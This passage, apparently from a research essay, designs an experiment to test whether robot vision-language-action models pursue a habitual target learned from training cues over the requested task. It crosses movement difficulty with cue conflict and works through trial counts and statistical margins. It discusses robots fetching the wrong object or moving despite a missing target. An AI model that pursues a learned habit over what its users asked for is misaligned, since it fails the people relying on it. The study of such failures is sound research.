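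A rise in wrong-task completions would not distinguish the three views, since all of them allow it while robots are getting steadier. A later fall would be more informative, if the robots had not become clumsier. Researchers also need to define "as fast" before running the test. One simple criterion is whether the wrong-target rate has halved by the time motor failures have halved.

The evidence so far is strongest for data diversity. Moving the coin in a small share of training levels changed what the CoinRun agent pursued, and VLAs follow requests in scenes where their training required it. π0.7 adds a little evidence. It did much worse on new short tasks when its developers removed the most diverse fifth of its robot data than when they removed a random fifth. But those scores combine aim and execution, so the diverse data may have improved only the movements.

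Since developers cannot cover every conflict, the disagreement depends on whether a robot that learns to ignore one misleading cue also ignores others. One discouraging example is the robots that learned to stay still when the instruction was gibberish but moved anyway when the requested object was missing. π0.7's reversed tasks are more encouraging, because the developers had collected no recordings of food going from the microwave to the fridge.

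Each side could also explain away an unfavourable result. Supporters of the thesis can say that the robots were not capable enough, and supporters of Millidge's view can blame narrow fine-tuning. Anyone who favours data diversity as the explanation can usually find some way in which the training was or wasn't varied. To rule out these excuses, the parties would have to agree beforehand on the skill level, the breadth of training, and the share of demonstrations in which the scene alone would predict the wrong task.

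### A test that crosses two factors

Researchers could test these predictions by independently varying how hard the movement is and whether the cue from training still matches the request. Suppose that in a robot's demonstrations, every trial at a blue counter ends with the kettle and every trial at a green counter ends with the cup, and that the robot can fetch either object at a plain counter. The tester then asks for either object at either coloured counter, with both objects present. With two colours, each object is the habitual one half of the time, so a robot that handles kettles better will not distort the overall comparison.

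To make the movement harder, the tester could start the arm in an unfamiliar pose or raise every counter by the same amount. The change has to affect both objects about equally and leave the colours visible. This gives four conditions:

| | Counter matches the request | Counter conflicts with the request |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar movement** | Shows how well the robot normally does | Shows whether it follows the request or the habit when its skill is intact |
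| **Harder movement** | Shows how much skill it loses | Shows whether difficulty also changes its target |

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the robot succeeds in 90% of matching trials with the familiar movement, 45% of matching trials with the harder one and 30% of conflicting trials with the familiar one. If difficulty affects only execution and conflict affects only aim, the success rate with both should be 30% × 45% / 90%, or 15%. A much lower rate would suggest difficulty and conflict interact. For example, the robot might fall back on its habit more often when it starts from an unfamiliar pose. The tester should also record which target the robot aims for in each trial, because success rates alone cannot confirm the explanation.

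Before the conflict trials, the tester needs to check that the robot can handle both the right object and the wrong one. The plain counters suit this test because neither object is the habitual one there. If the robot completes 29 attempts in a row with an object, the tester can be 95% confident that its success rate with that object is at least 90%. Testing both the cup and the kettle this way takes 58 trials if every attempt succeeds. The robot may not reach that standard with the harder movement. The tester can then still measure its skill with each object, but should not treat its failure to complete the wrong task as evidence of a sound goal.

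The tester also has to rule out a replayed movement. Once the arm has clearly started towards an object, a motorized tray could slide that object away from both its old position and the other object, far enough that a replayed movement couldn't reach it with a small correction at the end. The tester can then see whether the gripper follows it or closes where the object used to be.

Slow reactions can also look like replay. π0.7 computes 50 steps of movement at once and carries out 15 or 25 of them before switching to a newer plan, which takes 0.3 or 0.5 seconds on most of its robots. If the kettle moves just before the gripper closes, even a robot that tracks it perfectly will miss. The tester should therefore include moving objects in the skill check.

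### How many trials it would take

The number of trials depends on how often the robot reveals its target. To estimate a rate p to within a margin d at 95% confidence, a tester needs about

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

trials. For a wrong-target rate of 10% and a margin of 5 percentage points, this comes to 139. All of those have to be revealed trials. If 30% of trials reveal a target, the tester must run about 460, and if 90% do, about 155. At an assumed three minutes per trial, including putting everything back, that is about 23 hours of robot time compared with 8.

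Better motor skill also narrows the possible range of the wrong-target rate across all trials, which extra trials alone cannot do. With 460 trials and 30% revealed, if the wrong-target rate is 10% among the revealed trials, the rate among all trials could be anywhere from 3% to 73%. With 155 trials and 90% revealed, the same 10% gives a range of 9% to 19%. Testers would therefore do well to work on an easier movement or a better gripper before adding trials to the familiar-movement conditions.

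The whole experiment needs more trials than either figure. Measuring the rate this precisely in both conflict conditions would take about 615 trials if 90% of the trials with the familiar movement and 30% of those with the harder one revealed a target. The skill checks and the matching conditions add to this. Comparing two robots takes even more trials. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the wrong-target rate from 30% to 20%, the tester needs about 290 revealed trials with each robot.

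These calculations also assume that trials are independent, but repeated trials in one kitchen are not. If a tester ran 10 trials in each kitchen and the results within a kitchen had a correlation of 0.2, the test would need about 390 revealed trials instead of 139. Running a few trials in each of many kitchens is better.

Physical tests of this size are feasible, since RoboArena's testers ran 4,284 trials. But many published tests are much smaller. *When Vision Overrides Language*, for example, used 10 trials per instruction in its physical experiments. A robot that never goes for the wrong object in 10 revealed trials could still have a true wrong-target rate of up to about 26%.

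Outside laboratories may soon be able to run such a test on a leading model. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced a service that lets customers fine-tune the company's latest models on their own data and run them on their own robots. A laboratory could control the cue by recording the demonstrations at the blue and green counters itself. It would not control what the model had learned before fine-tuning, so it should first check how often the model goes for each object at both counters.
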